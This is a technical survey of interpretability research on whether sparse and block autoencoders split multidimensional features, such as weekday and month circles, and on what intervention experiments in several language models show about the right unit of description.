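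The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first measured how strongly the whole feature was present, so the full shape is closer to a cone than to a circle. The weekday atoms therefore look partly like a hierarchy, with a shared "weekday" direction and a part specific to each day. If the shared direction holds half of each atom's squared length, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.81 and days on opposite sides of the circle have a cosine of 0.05. With the same shared half, seven unordered concepts with mutually perpendicular specific parts would have a cosine of 0.5 for every pair. The pattern of cosines can therefore distinguish these two arrangements, but a method that keeps or drops each link at one threshold discards most of that information.

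Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable examples. They may have failed to recognise some, most features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may be few to find.

### Grouping latents by when they fire

Bhalla and colleagues group latents by their pattern of activity, using the same statistical model that they fitted to their synthetic data. This is the *Ising model*, which physicists first used for magnets. With s = 1 for a latent that fires on an input and s = −1 for one that does not, it gives each pattern of active latents a probability proportional to

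exp(Σ hᵢ sᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The *coupling* Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together once the state of every other latent is known, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are then independent. Simple correlations would also link two latents that merely both go with a third.

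An algorithm then searches for groups of latents with strong positive or negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues check whether a few principal components account for most of the variation in a group's codes.

The signs of the couplings in a group indicate how the SAE represents the feature. Averaging +1 for every positive coupling and −1 for every negative one gives a score between −1 and 1. A small group with a score near 1 indicates capture, because its latents fire together. A large group indicates shattering if its score is near −1 and dilution if its score is near 0.

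These rules don't fit one-sided atoms very well. In a perfectly captured circle with four basis atoms, the two opposite pairs never fire together, while the other four pairs do. The score is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33, which could easily be mistaken for dilution. A single line with one latent for each direction scores −1. Negative couplings also occur without subspaces. The latents for "starts with S" and "short" exclude each other because of absorption, and a letter latent with many such exceptions would form a large group near −1.

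Checking the codes does not reliably reveal a subspace that has been split among many latents. If twelve latents tile a circle and fire one at a time, equally often, the variation in their codes is spread evenly over eleven directions, so no small set of principal components stands out, even though the reconstructions all lie in a plane. Applying principal component analysis to the reconstructions, as Engels and colleagues do, would reveal the plane.

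### Did cosine similarity really fail?

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures for grouping Llama's latents, but on only three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and with the three best latents for each. Grouping latents by the cosine similarity of their atoms failed, and the correlation between the latents' outputs did no better. Ising couplings and the probability that one latent fires given that the other does gave the clearest groups. They argue that cosine similarity fails because the atoms of a captured subspace can be perpendicular, and the atoms that tile distant regions of a manifold need not be similar.

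Both points are correct, but the comparison is small. Nine latents make 36 pairs, and only nine of those pairs belong to the same manifold. The choice of latents may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. The three latents per manifold may have come from the greedy selection used in the reconstruction test, which avoids similar atoms. Suppose twelve atoms tile a circle and the first pick is the atom at 0 degrees. The atom at 30 degrees has a cosine of 0.87 with it but explains only a quarter of what is left, while the atom at 90 degrees explains all of it. The procedure would therefore pick two perpendicular atoms, even though every atom in the tiling has close neighbours.

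The comparison was also between pairs, while the method used on Mistral relies on chains of neighbours. That method found weekdays and months, so cosine similarity can help find subspaces, though it can miss some, especially captured ones.

One advantage of co-activation is that it does not depend on the atoms being close together. Applied to a BatchTopK SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that Bhalla and colleagues had not looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. But they call this kind of recovery unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing. Establishing that two rare latents exclude each other also takes a lot of data.

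### How much splitting comes from subspaces?

Researchers have shown that some groups of latents share a subspace: those for curve orientation in InceptionV1, for days and months in two language models, and for several smooth quantities in Llama. They found most of these cases by choosing concepts that were likely to be continuous or by searching clusters for recognisable shapes. The cases show that splitting can hide subspaces, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

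Engels and colleagues found that three of about 500 clusters they inspected in GPT-2 were clear circles (0.6%), as were two of about 2,000 in Mistral-7B (0.1%). These figures come closest to a count, but they don't estimate the share of splits that hide subspaces. A cluster is not the same as a split, the search considered only planes, and several GPT-2 clusters scored higher than the weekday cluster though no one could say what they represent. We also can't infer the share from Michaud and colleagues' finding that near-parallel latents are scarce in Gemma, or from Dalili and Mahdavi's covering bound, which does not imply that an SAE with dozens of active latents must split features of a few dimensions.

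Training can split a multidimensional feature even when the autoencoder uses blocks designed to hold whole subspaces instead of one-dimensional atoms. The block autoencoders in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* split features less often than SAEs do, but they still split some when there were exactly as many blocks as features, so spare blocks were not the cause. Two blocks began to specialise in the same feature at about the third pass through the data, then moved apart until they held nearly perpendicular parts of it.

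To estimate the share of splitting that subspaces cause, a researcher would need a random sample of splits. For each split, they could collect the latents that replace a single latent as the dictionary grows and count the dimensions their joint reconstructions occupy. If that count levels off while the number of latents keeps rising, it would suggest a subspace or combinations, which a test of independence could help to tell apart. For now, subspaces are known to cause some splitting and may plausibly cause much more, but absorption is the cause with the broadest direct evidence across SAEs.

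## Do autoencoders built from blocks find the block size or assume it?

Researchers who train block autoencoders have so far chosen the block size in advance. Dalili and Mahdavi gave every block six coordinates on GPT-2 and eight on Mistral-7B, while Fel and colleagues mostly used three on DINOv3 and sixteen on InceptionV1. Training can still influence how many of those coordinates a block uses and which features share a block. In the theory, this could happen through a penalty on each block's rank and a selection threshold that depends on the block's dimension.

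### Two designs

Dalili and Mahdavi call their design a subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA). Each block g has an encoder matrix E_g, which maps the activation x to signed coordinates z_g = E_g x. The block TopK rule then selects s blocks, and the decoder sums their contributions D_g z_g. Training minimizes the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of ‖D_g E_g‖_* over all blocks.

The expression ‖D_g E_g‖_* is the *nuclear norm* of the block's map from input to output, which is the sum of the map's singular values. A map that copies m perpendicular directions and sends all others to zero has rank m and nuclear norm m, so the penalty is a smooth substitute for the rank.

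Fel and colleagues built three variants, also with signed coordinates and a linear decoder. The *vanilla* featurizer learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the s blocks with the longest coordinate vectors. It caps the size of each decoder block so that a block can't distort the ranking by rescaling its coordinates. The *Grassmannian* featurizer keeps the directions within a block perpendicular, and its encoder is the transposed decoder multiplied by one learned number. The *group lasso* featurizer shortens every coordinate vector by a learned threshold and drops blocks whose vectors reach zero. It also penalises the lengths of the coordinate vectors, but only while more blocks are active than the researcher wants.

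None of the three includes a penalty on rank. In the Grassmannian version, every block has full rank by construction.

### What the nuclear norm can find

Theorem 3 of Dalili and Mahdavi concerns a single feature whose values are spread uniformly over a full sphere of radius t in m dimensions. Suppose one block is active per input, each block has at least m coordinates, and λ lies between 0 and t²/m. Then, at every global minimum of the objective, almost every input activates the same block, and that block's map spans exactly the feature subspace. For a circle, a six-coordinate block would use two dimensions and leave the other four unused.

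The theorem also covers tilings, since a block is free to use only one direction. Write W_g for D_g E_g. The proof runs as follows:

1. The choice of active block cuts the sphere into regions. Let S_g be the contribution of region g to the mean of xxᵀ. These contributions add up to (t²/m)P, where P is the projection onto the feature subspace.
2. No S_g has an eigenvalue above t²/m, so ‖W_g‖_* is at least (m/t²) times the trace of W_g S_g.
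3. Putting this into the objective and completing the square gives a lower bound of λm − λ²m²/(4t²). A single block with the map (1 − λm/(2t²))P reaches it.
4. If two blocks both receive a positive share of the inputs, each region contains variation in all m dimensions. Every S_g then has its largest eigenvalue strictly below t²/m, the inequality in step 2 is strict, and the objective stays above its minimum.

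For the unit circle with λ = 0.1, the single block achieves a loss of 0.19. Two blocks that each take the half of the points nearest to one axis achieve 0.33 at best. Sixteen single directions achieve only 0.96, compared with 1 for reconstructing nothing. Without the penalty, they could reconstruct the circle to within 10%. The gap is so wide because the penalty applies to every map in the dictionary, active or not. Unlike the dictionary's share of a description length, the penalty does not shrink as the data grow.

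So the nuclear norm separates a plane from a tiling of it, but the separation is based on the number of dimensions that the values span. It would treat seven fixed weekdays in a plane the same way. One block again gives 0.19, while seven single directions, one for each day, give 0.58.

### Why it cannot find the partition

With more than one feature, a block can be too large as well as too small. Take two circles in perpendicular planes, each present on half of the inputs and never together. Two blocks of two dimensions give an objective of 0.36 at λ = 0.1. One block of four dimensions also gives 0.36, because the nuclear norms of maps on perpendicular subspaces add. If the planes overlap, the merged block can have the smaller penalty. The nuclear norm limits the total number of directions in use, but it does not depend on how perpendicular directions are divided into blocks.

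If the two circles sometimes occur together, merging them also frees one of the s active places. But merging can cause interference, because when only the first circle is present, the merged block still picks up whatever other features project onto the second plane and adds it to the reconstruction. Theorem 3 covers only a single feature, so how these two effects balance in a real network has to be tested empirically.

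The rank that results from the penalty also depends on how often a feature occurs. Suppose a direction contributes a mean square of v over all inputs, including those without the feature. The best map scales that direction by 1 − λ/(2v), or drops it if v ≤ λ/2. In InceptionV1's curve feature, the strongest of the three main planes has about five times the variance of the weakest. A λ just small enough to keep all six directions of these planes would remove every direction of an otherwise identical feature that occurred one sixth as often.

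Dalili and Mahdavi tested the penalty on synthetic activations, each a sum of eight features drawn from 128, with known dimensions from one to eight. The autoencoder had 128 blocks of ten coordinates. They counted how many singular values of a block's map hold 90% of its squared size:

| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks matched to one-dimensional features | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Blocks matched to eight-dimensional features | 8.1 | 7.9 |
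| Variance explained, all features | 98.3% | 97.2% |

The penalty moves the ranks closer to the true dimensions, but anyone reading dimensions off these blocks would still mistake a one-dimensional feature for a four-dimensional one. The extra directions may be reconstructing parts of other features. Eight features together have 36 dimensions on average, while eight active blocks together have 80 coordinates.

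The theorem also leaves open whether a learned encoder selects the right blocks when several features are present. For a known dictionary, Dalili and Mahdavi cite a guarantee for a slower, step-by-step selection method. It holds if s < ½(1 + 1/μ), where s is the number of active blocks and μ bounds the cosine between directions in different blocks. In one of their GPT-2 autoencoders, the largest cosine between two blocks had a median of 0.131 across pairs. Even if no pair exceeded that value, the guarantee would cover at most four active blocks, and this autoencoder used ten. Selection may still work with ten, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but no theorem guarantees it.

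### A threshold that depends on volume

The prior from which Fel and colleagues derived block sparsity also sets a price for each block. If a block is present with probability π, its coordinates fill a ball of radius R and the noise has variance σ², the block should be active only if it lowers half the squared error by more than

σ² · log( ((1 − π)/π) · vol(b, R) ),

where vol(b, R) is the volume of the ball in b dimensions. They point out that this volume grows as R^b, so a feature receives b dimensions only if it "earns them in reconstruction". If blocks of different sizes competed, this could in principle set the size.

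The trouble is that a volume depends on the units of measurement. The derivation picks the single most probable code, which means comparing the probability that a block is absent with a probability *density* over its coordinates. Adding up the probability over all the coordinates a block might have avoids this. For small noise, it divides the volume by (2πσ²)^(b/2), and the units cancel. Here are the thresholds, in multiples of σ², for π = 1% and R = 10σ:

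| Block dimension | Published formula, σ = 1 | Published formula, σ = 0.01 | Probability added up, any units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 12.9 | −0.9 | 10.2 |

The first two columns of thresholds describe the same data in different units, but the threshold rises with dimension in one and falls so far in the other that activating a block is rewarded. The last column gives sensible thresholds, but computing them requires knowing R and σ for the features.

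None of the three featurizers uses this threshold in training. The vanilla and Grassmannian featurizers keep a fixed number of blocks, and the group lasso featurizer is trained toward a target number. All blocks in a dictionary have the same size b, so blocks of different sizes never compete.

### Reconstruction error only prefers extremes

Without such a penalty, making blocks larger never raises the lowest possible error if the number of blocks and the number of active blocks stay the same, because any dictionary with blocks of b directions becomes one with b + 1 if we add an unused direction to each block. The error can keep falling until a single block spans the activation space. Fel and colleagues saw error fall with block size in all three featurizers. The gain over single directions was largest in narrow dictionaries, because a wide one can cover a feature with several small blocks.

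If we instead fix the total number of directions and the number of active coordinates, the result reverses. Choosing 20 blocks of six directions is a special case of choosing 60 blocks of two, which is a special case of choosing 120 single directions, so the ordinary SAE with signed coordinates can reach the lowest error. The lowest error therefore comes from the largest or the smallest blocks, depending on what the researcher holds constant, and neither comparison favours a size in between.

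Performance on other tasks does not settle the question either. For each ImageNet class, Fel and colleagues looked for the block in a DINOv3 featurizer that best detects it. The F1 score generally rose with block size, but they fitted the best direction inside each block, and a larger block has more directions to choose from.

### Recovery when the features are known

Fel and colleagues built a synthetic test with 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half are line segments, and the rest are circles, spheres, helices and other shapes that span two or three dimensions. Each activation is the sum of four features, with no noise added. After training, they matched each feature to the block whose firing best predicted when the feature was present, then measured how much of the feature's variance that block alone reconstructed.

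The three block featurizers scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 possible with the true subspaces. A TopK SAE scored 0.53, even though it was allowed as many atoms per feature as the feature has dimensions. Its coordinates were signed, so the low score does not come from the one-sidedness that affects such measurements in ordinary SAEs. The gap is good evidence that a block keeps a feature together better than separately selected atoms do.

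Fel and colleagues report each method at its best setting in a sweep over block size, sparsity and width, so their results are not evidence that training found the block size. The best vanilla featurizer had four coordinates per block, more than any feature needed, and four active blocks, the true number of active features. With a real network, the true features aren't known, so they can't be used to choose the best setting.

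In Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic test, which had features of up to 16 dimensions, the number of blocks used for a feature depended on the chosen block size. Without the rank penalty, autoencoders with blocks of 16 coordinates represented nearly every feature in one block, whether it had one dimension or twelve. With blocks of eight, features of 12 and 16 dimensions took two blocks each. These smaller blocks explained only 92% of the variance of one-dimensional features, compared with over 99% for TopK atoms.

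Fel and colleagues also ran two other designs with multidimensional units on their test. The mixture of factor analysers in *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes the activation space as Gaussian regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation. It scored 0.38, because it treats each activation as coming from one region and cannot represent a sum of four features. When Fel and colleagues kept its learned subspaces but allowed several to add up, the score rose to 0.88. Francel's SMixAE (2026) routes activations to small groups of coordinates after a leaky rectifier. It scored 0.71, which rose to 0.85 when Fel and colleagues removed the rectifier and selected blocks separately for each input.

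Shafran and colleagues also set the dimension by hand. They gave every region ten directions, as a compromise between detail and the resources needed for training, and trained models with 1,000 to 32,000 regions on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In models with more regions, a larger share of the regions were narrow, such as those for a single word in different contexts. Broader concepts such as emotions were spread over several neighbouring regions, so concepts were still split even though each unit was multidimensional.

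Their model has an advantage for choosing a dimension because it assigns a probability density to each activation. A region that spreads into unnecessary directions gives lower density to the points it contains. Comparing the probability of new activations under different ranks could therefore favour an intermediate rank, which reconstruction error cannot do. The favoured rank would still depend on the assumption that regions are Gaussian.

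### Results on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi's main comparison uses 24,576 directions and 120 active coordinates for every model. SASA groups the directions into 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active. For each measure, the table shows the best of the ordinary SAEs (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka).

| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
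| Mean absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Mean absorption, ten concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Predicting the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Preserving the model's next-word predictions | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automatic interpretation | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Full absorption counts cases where all of a letter's main latents are off while another latent supplies much of the letter's direction. This may understate SASA's absorption, since a coordinate counts as on whenever anything activates its block. Mean absorption is the safer measure because it compares the sizes of the contributions. SASA's advantage on mean absorption also varies with the setting. With 60 active coordinates, BatchTopK had slightly lower first-letter absorption than SASA on both measures.

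Member prediction tests whether the units that detect a family, such as weekdays, also reveal which member is present. The classifier's input is either the coordinates of one block or the outputs of up to six SAE latents. A latent qualifies only if it fires on at least half of the family's examples. A latent for Monday alone would usually fail that requirement, so the test excludes the latents that would identify the day in a tiling. In a smaller dictionary with 30 active latents, raising the limit from six latents to 24 did not change the SAEs' accuracy, presumably because no more latents qualified. The result shows that a block keeps the information in one place, but not that the SAE has lost it.

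Blocks may get a lower interpretation score because a block that covers several related things is harder to describe. To compute the score, a language model writes a description of each unit and then uses it to predict which texts activate the unit.

Dalili and Mahdavi also varied the block size, in dictionaries of 12,288 directions. With 120 active coordinates, the results were:

| Coordinates per block | Active blocks | Next-word predictions preserved | Family absorption | Member prediction, up to 24 directions |
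|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (TopK SAE) | 120 | 99.5% | 49.7% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 60 | 99.0% | 51.4% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 30 | 98.8% | 36.0% | 95.7% |
| 6 | 20 | 98.5% | 25.5% | 95.7% |
| 8 | 15 | 98.4% | 5.1% | 91.4% |

The best block size differs between columns. Reconstruction is best with single directions, as expected from the nesting argument, and absorption is lowest with the largest blocks. A block that filled the whole space would have no absorption, so absorption cannot set an upper limit on block size. Member prediction peaks in between, at four to six coordinates, but the peak moves to four with 240 active coordinates. I think these results show that blocks of several coordinates are useful, but not that a block size of six is a property of GPT-2.

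### Is a block for time one feature?

Group 1473, one of the learned blocks in GPT-2, responds to days, months, years and seasons. When Dalili and Mahdavi projected its six-dimensional codes onto their main directions of variation, the four categories fell in distinct regions. Engels and colleagues had found separate circles for days, months and years in GPT-2, so the block may have merged several features.

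Whether the block holds one feature or several depends partly on the definition of a feature. A word is rarely a day and a month at once, so if each category has its own directions within the block, the block is a mixture under Engels and colleagues' formula and therefore reducible. Huang and Hahn would more naturally treat mutually exclusive values as one variable. The categories might instead share directions, since three circles in separate planes plus a common direction for "time" would need seven dimensions, and the block has six. Measuring the subspace that each category spans inside the block, and how far those subspaces overlap, would show whether they do.

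The published plot of months in a ring inside this block is weak evidence, because Dalili and Mahdavi made it by fitting a linear projection that moves the 12 monthly averages towards evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. With six coordinates, such a fit would explain about 55% of the variance even if the averages were random.

Similarly, one block in GPT-2 contains sports, championships and awards in three clusters, and one in Mistral-7B contains cities, countries and continents. However, eight blocks in Mistral-7B met the criteria for responding to month names, and two of them supplied 67% of the eight blocks' combined activity. In an ordinary SAE, 77 latents met the criteria. The method can therefore put several categories in one block and spread a single category over several blocks. A block of two coordinates could not have held all the time words in GPT-2 and preserved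 their differences, so finding them together in a block of six is weak evidence that the network treats them as one feature.

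## Does the network's own computation settle which description is right?

Engels and colleagues list as a limitation that their definition of an irreducible feature is purely statistical and does not involve interventions, in which researchers change part of an activation while the network runs and record how the output changes. Later layers take the activation as input, which suggests a functional criterion, that the right unit is the one their outputs depend on. A block is favoured if later layers act on a whole plane in one operation, and atoms are favoured if those layers contain separate detectors for separate regions of the plane. Researchers use interventions to test which is the case.

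### What would count as evidence

A linear readout alone cannot show which description is right. Suppose a later layer takes the dot product of the activation x with a fixed vector w. If a block with directions D and coordinates z reconstructs x exactly, the dot product equals (Dᵀw)·z. If atoms a₁, a₂, … with coefficients f₁, f₂, … reconstruct x exactly, the dot product equals f₁(w·a₁) + f₂(w·a₂) + …, which is the same number.

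Rotations have the same problem. An attention head, the part of a language model that moves information between positions in the text, compares two activations x and y through a score xᵀAy. If the matrix A rotates one circle by an angle δ before comparing it with another, the score for angles θ and θ′ is cos(θ − θ′ − δ). With 32 atoms on each circle, we can write the same head as a table of 1,024 atom-to-atom weights. The table gives nearly the same scores, but all its entries follow from the single angle δ. A rotation therefore favours the block because the block gives a much shorter description of the head, even though the atom description is also accurate.

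For weekdays, even a rotation is hard to recognise. Adding two days rotates the circle by 103 degrees, which moves each weekday exactly onto another. A lookup table with seven entries gives the same answers, so only a test at points between the weekdays could distinguish the rotation from the table.

Thresholds are more informative. Suppose each weekday has its own neuron, which fires only when its dot product with a point on the unit circle is above 0.95. Each neuron then fires within 18 degrees of its day, and the days are 51 degrees apart, which leaves a 15-degree gap between neighboring days where no neuron fires. Such a gap would be good evidence that the network reads each day separately. The absence of a gap is much weaker evidence for a block, because separate neurons with a threshold of 0.5 have overlapping ranges and also produce a smooth response. Some smoothness is guaranteed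 anyway, because the output of these networks is a continuous function of the activation.

### Moving a weekday around its circle

Engels and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind on circles that represent concepts in a language model. They used 49 weekday prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 month prompts, such as "Four months from January is". Mistral-7B answered 31 weekday prompts and 125 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 and 10 right, so a circle can be present in a network that can't do the task.

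The intervention had three steps:

1. Take the activations at the word for the day or month, reduce them to their five main directions of variation, and fit a linear map from these to a unit circle with the days or months in order.
2. Replace the activation's point on the circle with the point for a different day or month.
3. Set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all prompts, so that no other copy of the information can affect the answer.

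The experiment covered every possible substitution, 294 for weekdays and 1,584 for months, and measured how far the original answer's score fell below the new answer's. In early layers, changing only the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the substituted day or month. It usually worked better than replacing all five main directions. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the network copies the information to the last word of the prompt.

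They also tried the weekday plane they had found in Mistral-7B by clustering SAE atoms. At layer 8, the new answer was ahead by 2.01 in log-probability on average (a factor of about 7), compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. The SAE plane transferred better to layer 6, where it still gave 2.32 while the circle fitted at layer 8 had no effect.

The intervention is strong evidence that the plane encodes the day of the week, but much weaker evidence about whether the plane holds one two-dimensional block or seven one-dimensional atoms, because seven atoms in the same plane would respond in the same way.

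Engels and colleagues then moved the point to places where activations don't normally occur, using 100 angles and distances from the centre of up to twice the circle's radius. They recorded which weekday got the highest score and concluded that Mistral-7B encodes the day in the angle. But the result would also depend only on the angle, with the plane divided into seven equal wedges, if later layers compared the point with seven evenly spaced atoms and the largest dot product determined the day. Their finding that "very late on Monday" lies nearer to Tuesday doesn't distinguish the two descriptions either, since they plotted those activations without testing whether any later layer uses the difference.

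### A circle that the addition does not use

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by first computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by turning a circle of months.

Their main evidence comes from swapping parts of activations between prompts. They trained a method to find the subspace that carries the answer, and at layer 18 they copied its contents from "6+8=" into prompts about months. The model then answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. When they copied in the other direction, the model answered "14", or sometimes "114", in over 60% of cases. Even when the model got a month question wrong, as with "twenty months after October", the copied activation often contained the correct sum. At the last word of the prompt, where the addition happens,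 they could not reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25.

At least for Llama 3.1, this undermines the conclusion by Engels and colleagues that these circles are the fundamental unit of computation in such tasks. It does not contradict their experiment, which changed the circle at the word for the month in a slightly older model. The circle there may well supply the starting month.

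The conversion to a number also gives some evidence about blocks and atoms. The network stores the sums on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so 4 and 14 share a position on the circle of period 10. Every linear function of the month circle repeats after 12 months, so no linear map can turn the month circle alone into a circle of period 10. The network must either use more dimensions of the month's representation or treat some months separately. In either case, the plane of the month circle would not be the whole unit.

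Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the *other* neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Some look like thresholded detectors in how they respond to their inputs. For example, one part of a period-5 neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and another part responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Each neuron writes its own direction in the plane for its period, as an atom would, but no single neuron holds the sum, because the angle of their combined vector gives the answer.

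### Counting characters

The best evidence that a network acts on a whole manifold comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, but its input consists of word fragments without character counts.

This count can be described in two ways. The first uses ten latents from a dictionary of 10 million. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and at most positions about two of them are active. The second is the smooth, twisting curve formed by the average activations for counts from 1 to 150. Six dimensions hold 95% of the curve's variance. Rebuilding the activations from the ten latents gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

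Interventions confirmed that the six dimensions matter for predicting line breaks. Removing them raised the model's prediction error substantially only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, replacing the true count's average activation in those dimensions with another count's average changed whether the model broke the line.

The model represents the current character count and the line width as separate curves, and compares them to detect the end of a line. The two curves are only weakly aligned at first, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. The attention heads that detect the boundary transform both curves so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger line width. The attention score is therefore highest when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the characters remaining.

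One transformation with one offset works across the whole range of counts. A description in terms of latents has to list the interactions between every count latent and every width latent, and it would not explain why those interactions follow the same pattern. This is good evidence that the whole curve is a useful unit for describing these heads.

By contrast, each important first-layer head that helps construct the count writes along almost a single direction, and the curve appears only when the heads' outputs are added together. As with the addition neurons in Llama, separate components write in separate directions, and later components use the sum. Which unit the network uses can therefore depend on which component one looks at.

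The model's accuracy also depends on more than the shape of the curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that pushing a model's count representation towards an idealised helix produced a much closer match to the helix than ordinary training on the line-breaking task (an R² of 0.93 against 0.73), but less accurate line breaks (an average error of 7.3 characters against 4.6). Training towards an evenly spaced line gave a slightly larger average error of 8.4 characters.

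### Steering along a curve

If a feature is a curve, moving an activation along it should change the output in an orderly way. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved an activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

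Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, while on the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. To measure the difference, they added up how much the outputs on each path differed from the model's ordinary outputs. They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the output change in the natural order, and compared the resulting path with the fitted curve.

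| Task | Distance from ordinary outputs, curved path | Distance, straight path | Fit of the reverse search to the curve (R²) | Fit of a straight line to the curve (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The results clearly favour a curve over a straight line, but they don't distinguish a block from atoms. The curved path goes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday because it was fitted to them. If the days were seven separate atoms, a path that visited them in order should produce the same sequence of answers. A block explains the results no better, because its coordinates can take any values and the straight path also stays inside its subspace. If anything, the results suggest that a block allows too much, and that the description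 should also specify the curve inside it.

On a perfect circle with linear readers, Tuesday and then Wednesday would still score highest along the middle 29% of a straight path from Monday to Thursday. If the path jumps over those days, the curve probably bends through more than two dimensions, or the readers are not linear.

The weekday experiments are also limited by the model's output, since no single word names a value between Tuesday and Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues ran a better test on a small video model of a car on a hill, where the car's position is continuous. Steering along the curve produced frames with the car at intermediate positions, while steering along the straight path produced blurred or ambiguous frames. Bhalla and colleagues similarly found that Llama's answers changed smoothly when they moved its activations between values of continuous concepts and asked it for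 colour names or descriptions of temperature.

Bhalla and colleagues also argue that steering with a single atom often fails because it pushes the activation off the manifold. This is true if one only adds the atom. For example, if the seven weekdays lie evenly spaced on a circle, adding Thursday's atom to Monday's gives a vector that points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday and has less than half the normal length. But removing Monday's atom at the same time gives exactly Thursday. The failure is a good reason to steer with groups of atoms, but not evidence that the atoms are the wrong description.

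### Removing a block

Dalili and Mahdavi intervened on learned blocks instead of fitted curves. They gave Mistral-7B prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", changed the layer 8 activation at the first "Monday", and measured the total probability that the next word would be a weekday. They did the same with months. In one intervention, they removed the activation's component in the eight-dimensional subspace of the block that best detects the concept. In the other, they added a vector from that subspace in prompts where a weekday or month was unlikely to come next.

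| Intervention | None | Chosen block | Next-best block for the same concept | Block for the other concept | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove, months | 86.1% | 40.9% | 85.9% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| Remove, weekdays | 90.0% | 45.2% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Add at double strength, months | 5.6% | 78.7% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| Add at double strength, weekdays | 5.0% | 80.1% | 11.3% | 8.7% | 5.9% |

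The controls make this convincing evidence that the chosen blocks affect months and weekdays specifically, but it doesn't establish that the network uses the eight dimensions together. The measure adds up the probabilities of all twelve months, so it tracks whether the model predicts a month, not which one. A single "month" direction could be enough to produce the effect, and the successful additions did use a single vector. A more direct test would remove the block's directions one at a time, or remove the same number of SAE atoms for comparison.

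### When an intervention misleads

An intervention can also produce an activation that the network never encounters in ordinary use. Training does little to control how the network responds to such activations, so the response may not reflect normal computation. Engels and colleagues replaced most of the activation with an average and moved the rest as far as twice the normal distance from the centre. Feucht and colleagues had to steer the number circles at ten times their usual size, and suggest that these features alone may not fully override later computation. Gurnee and colleagues stayed closer to normal activations by substituting averages from real text. They also warn that removing a subspace can damage other features that share it, but think this matters less for the character count because the count is active almost all the time.

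Staying close to the data still leaves more than one choice of units. Wurgaft and colleagues cite an argument by Sutter and others that arbitrarily complex units allow trivial solutions that fit the interventions, and propose restricting the units to coordinates on manifolds fitted to ordinary activations. This rules out many contrived units, but a fine tiling of the same manifold also fits ordinary activations, so it would satisfy the restriction.

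### The case for keeping both descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two views of the same object. They say the latents describe the character count completely, apart from reconstruction error, but take more effort to understand than the curve. They call this extra effort a *complexity tax*. In their view, an explanation that uses many latents can be true but needlessly complicated.

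On this view, the choice of description depends on its use. Gurnee and colleagues found the counting mechanism by looking at latents, after an attempt with probes alone had gone badly because they didn't know which quantities to look for. The latents also let them trace one prediction step by step. The curve was more useful for explaining how an attention head handles every line width, but it required ordering the activations by a known quantity, the character count, and many concepts have no such scale.

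In a 2024 note for Anthropic, Chris Olah similarly considers it much more important that features behave linearly than that they are one-dimensional. By linear he means that features combine by addition, and that scaling a feature changes its intensity but not its meaning. A multidimensional feature can meet both conditions, so most interpretability work could continue with little change if some features were multidimensional. Olah leaves open whether some manifolds have a privileged set of one-dimensional features, and he is not confident that any of his definitions will last.

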